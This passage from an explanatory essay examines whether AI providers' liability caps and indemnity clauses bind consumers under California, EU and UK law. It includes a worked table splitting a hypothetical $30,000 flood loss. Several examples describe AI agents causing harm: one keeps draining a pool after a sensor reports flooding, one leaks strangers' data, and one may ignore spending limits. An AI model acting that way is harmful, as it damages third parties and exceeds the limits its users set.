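A user who agreed to a clause may not have to honour it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's US terms both use California law, under which courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause. The user has to show some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it says, though a lot of one can make up for less of the other. The fact that users can't negotiate a standard contract helps show that it was made unfairly. To show that its content is unfair, a user might argue that nobody paying $20 a month expects to insure an AI company against lawsuits. The result is hard to predict, since liability caps are common and courts enforce many of them.

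Other Californian rules are more definite. A company can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and generally can't do so for gross negligence. Courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for another's active negligence under a broadly worded indemnity that doesn't mention it. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't expressly cover claims caused by the company's own negligence, so a court might enforce the clause in general but not for a loss the company negligently caused.

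European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a clause the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair clause doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains binding. The directive lists clauses that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a company performs badly. Pandit and colleagues think the disclaimers they read may fit that description.

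A cap can also fail because another law guarantees compensation. The EU's new product liability directive bars a provider from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Consumers also have rights when a digital service doesn't work as it should. Google's *Privacy & Terms* page for Germany calls these rights a "legal guarantee".

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test and forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. It also requires a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content to repair the damage or pay for it, if reasonable care would have prevented it. This rule might have helped Davidov had he lived in Britain, but it isn't certain that an agent run on the provider's computers counts as digital content rather than a service, or that family photographs count as digital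 content. If both do, a £100 cap on compensation for the photographs would have to pass the fairness test.

These rules don't bind the strangers whose data Alice's agent leaked, because they never agreed to them. Alice's contract with the provider can't reduce what those people may claim from her or from the provider. It can only change how she and the provider divide the cost afterwards.

### A hypothetical $30,000 loss

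Suppose a woman tells her agent to drain her swimming pool overnight. The water floods a neighbour's workshop and ruins $30,000 of equipment. A court finds her 30% at fault because she had noticed that the drain ran towards the workshop, and the provider 70% at fault because the agent carried on after a sensor reported flooding. She pays $20 a month for the agent. She and the provider can both afford to pay damages, and we can ignore legal costs for now.

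| Contract between user and provider | User finally bears | Provider finally bears | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | $9,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 |
| Indemnity and cap fully enforced | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Indemnity and cap struck down | $9,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 |

In the second row, the provider pays the neighbour its $21,000 and then recovers that sum from the user under the indemnity. If she sues the provider for supplying a faulty agent, a cap of six months' fees limits her to $120, so she would still bear $29,880 if she won. If the indemnity also covers the provider's legal fees, her total could rise well above $30,000.

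The indemnity is worth only as much as the user can pay. If she has nothing left after paying her own $9,000, the provider bears its $21,000 anyway. The court might also decide that the indemnity, though valid, doesn't cover the provider's own carelessness.

A liability cap can leave the user bearing more of a loss even without an indemnity. In states that let a victim collect the whole loss from any party at fault, the neighbour might collect all $30,000 from the user. She would normally recover $21,000 from the provider. If a cap of 12 months' fees applied to that claim, she would get back $240 and bear $29,760. She could argue that a cap like OpenAI's, on liability "under these Terms", doesn't cover a claim for the provider's share of a neighbour's loss. Anthropic's US cap is harder to avoid, because it covers anything "in any way related to" the service.

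### What the clauses reveal about blame

The woman was 30% at fault in every row of the table, even when she paid for everything. People often agree to pay for things that aren't their fault. Someone who hires a car may owe the first $1,000 of any damage, including a scratch that a stranger made in a car park, and nobody blames them for it. A clause that makes a user responsible for "all Actions" works the same way.

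Terms can still be evidence of what someone knew. If a user read that an agent might ignore spending limits and then gave it her life savings, the warning would count against her. But a ticked box beside a general warning would prove little about what she knew. The same warning may be better evidence against the provider, since it shows that the company knew its agent might not do what customers intend.

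A contract can also describe what careful people would do anyway. OpenAI's terms require users to monitor their accounts, and someone who lets an agent make payments for a month without checking a bank statement is probably careless, because a reasonable person would have checked. That would be true even if the terms didn't mention monitoring. But the clause that makes users responsible for "all Actions" doesn't describe careful conduct. Every customer accepts the same clause, so it gives Alice, who told her agent to ask first, the same responsibility as someone who told an agent to get into the class by any means.
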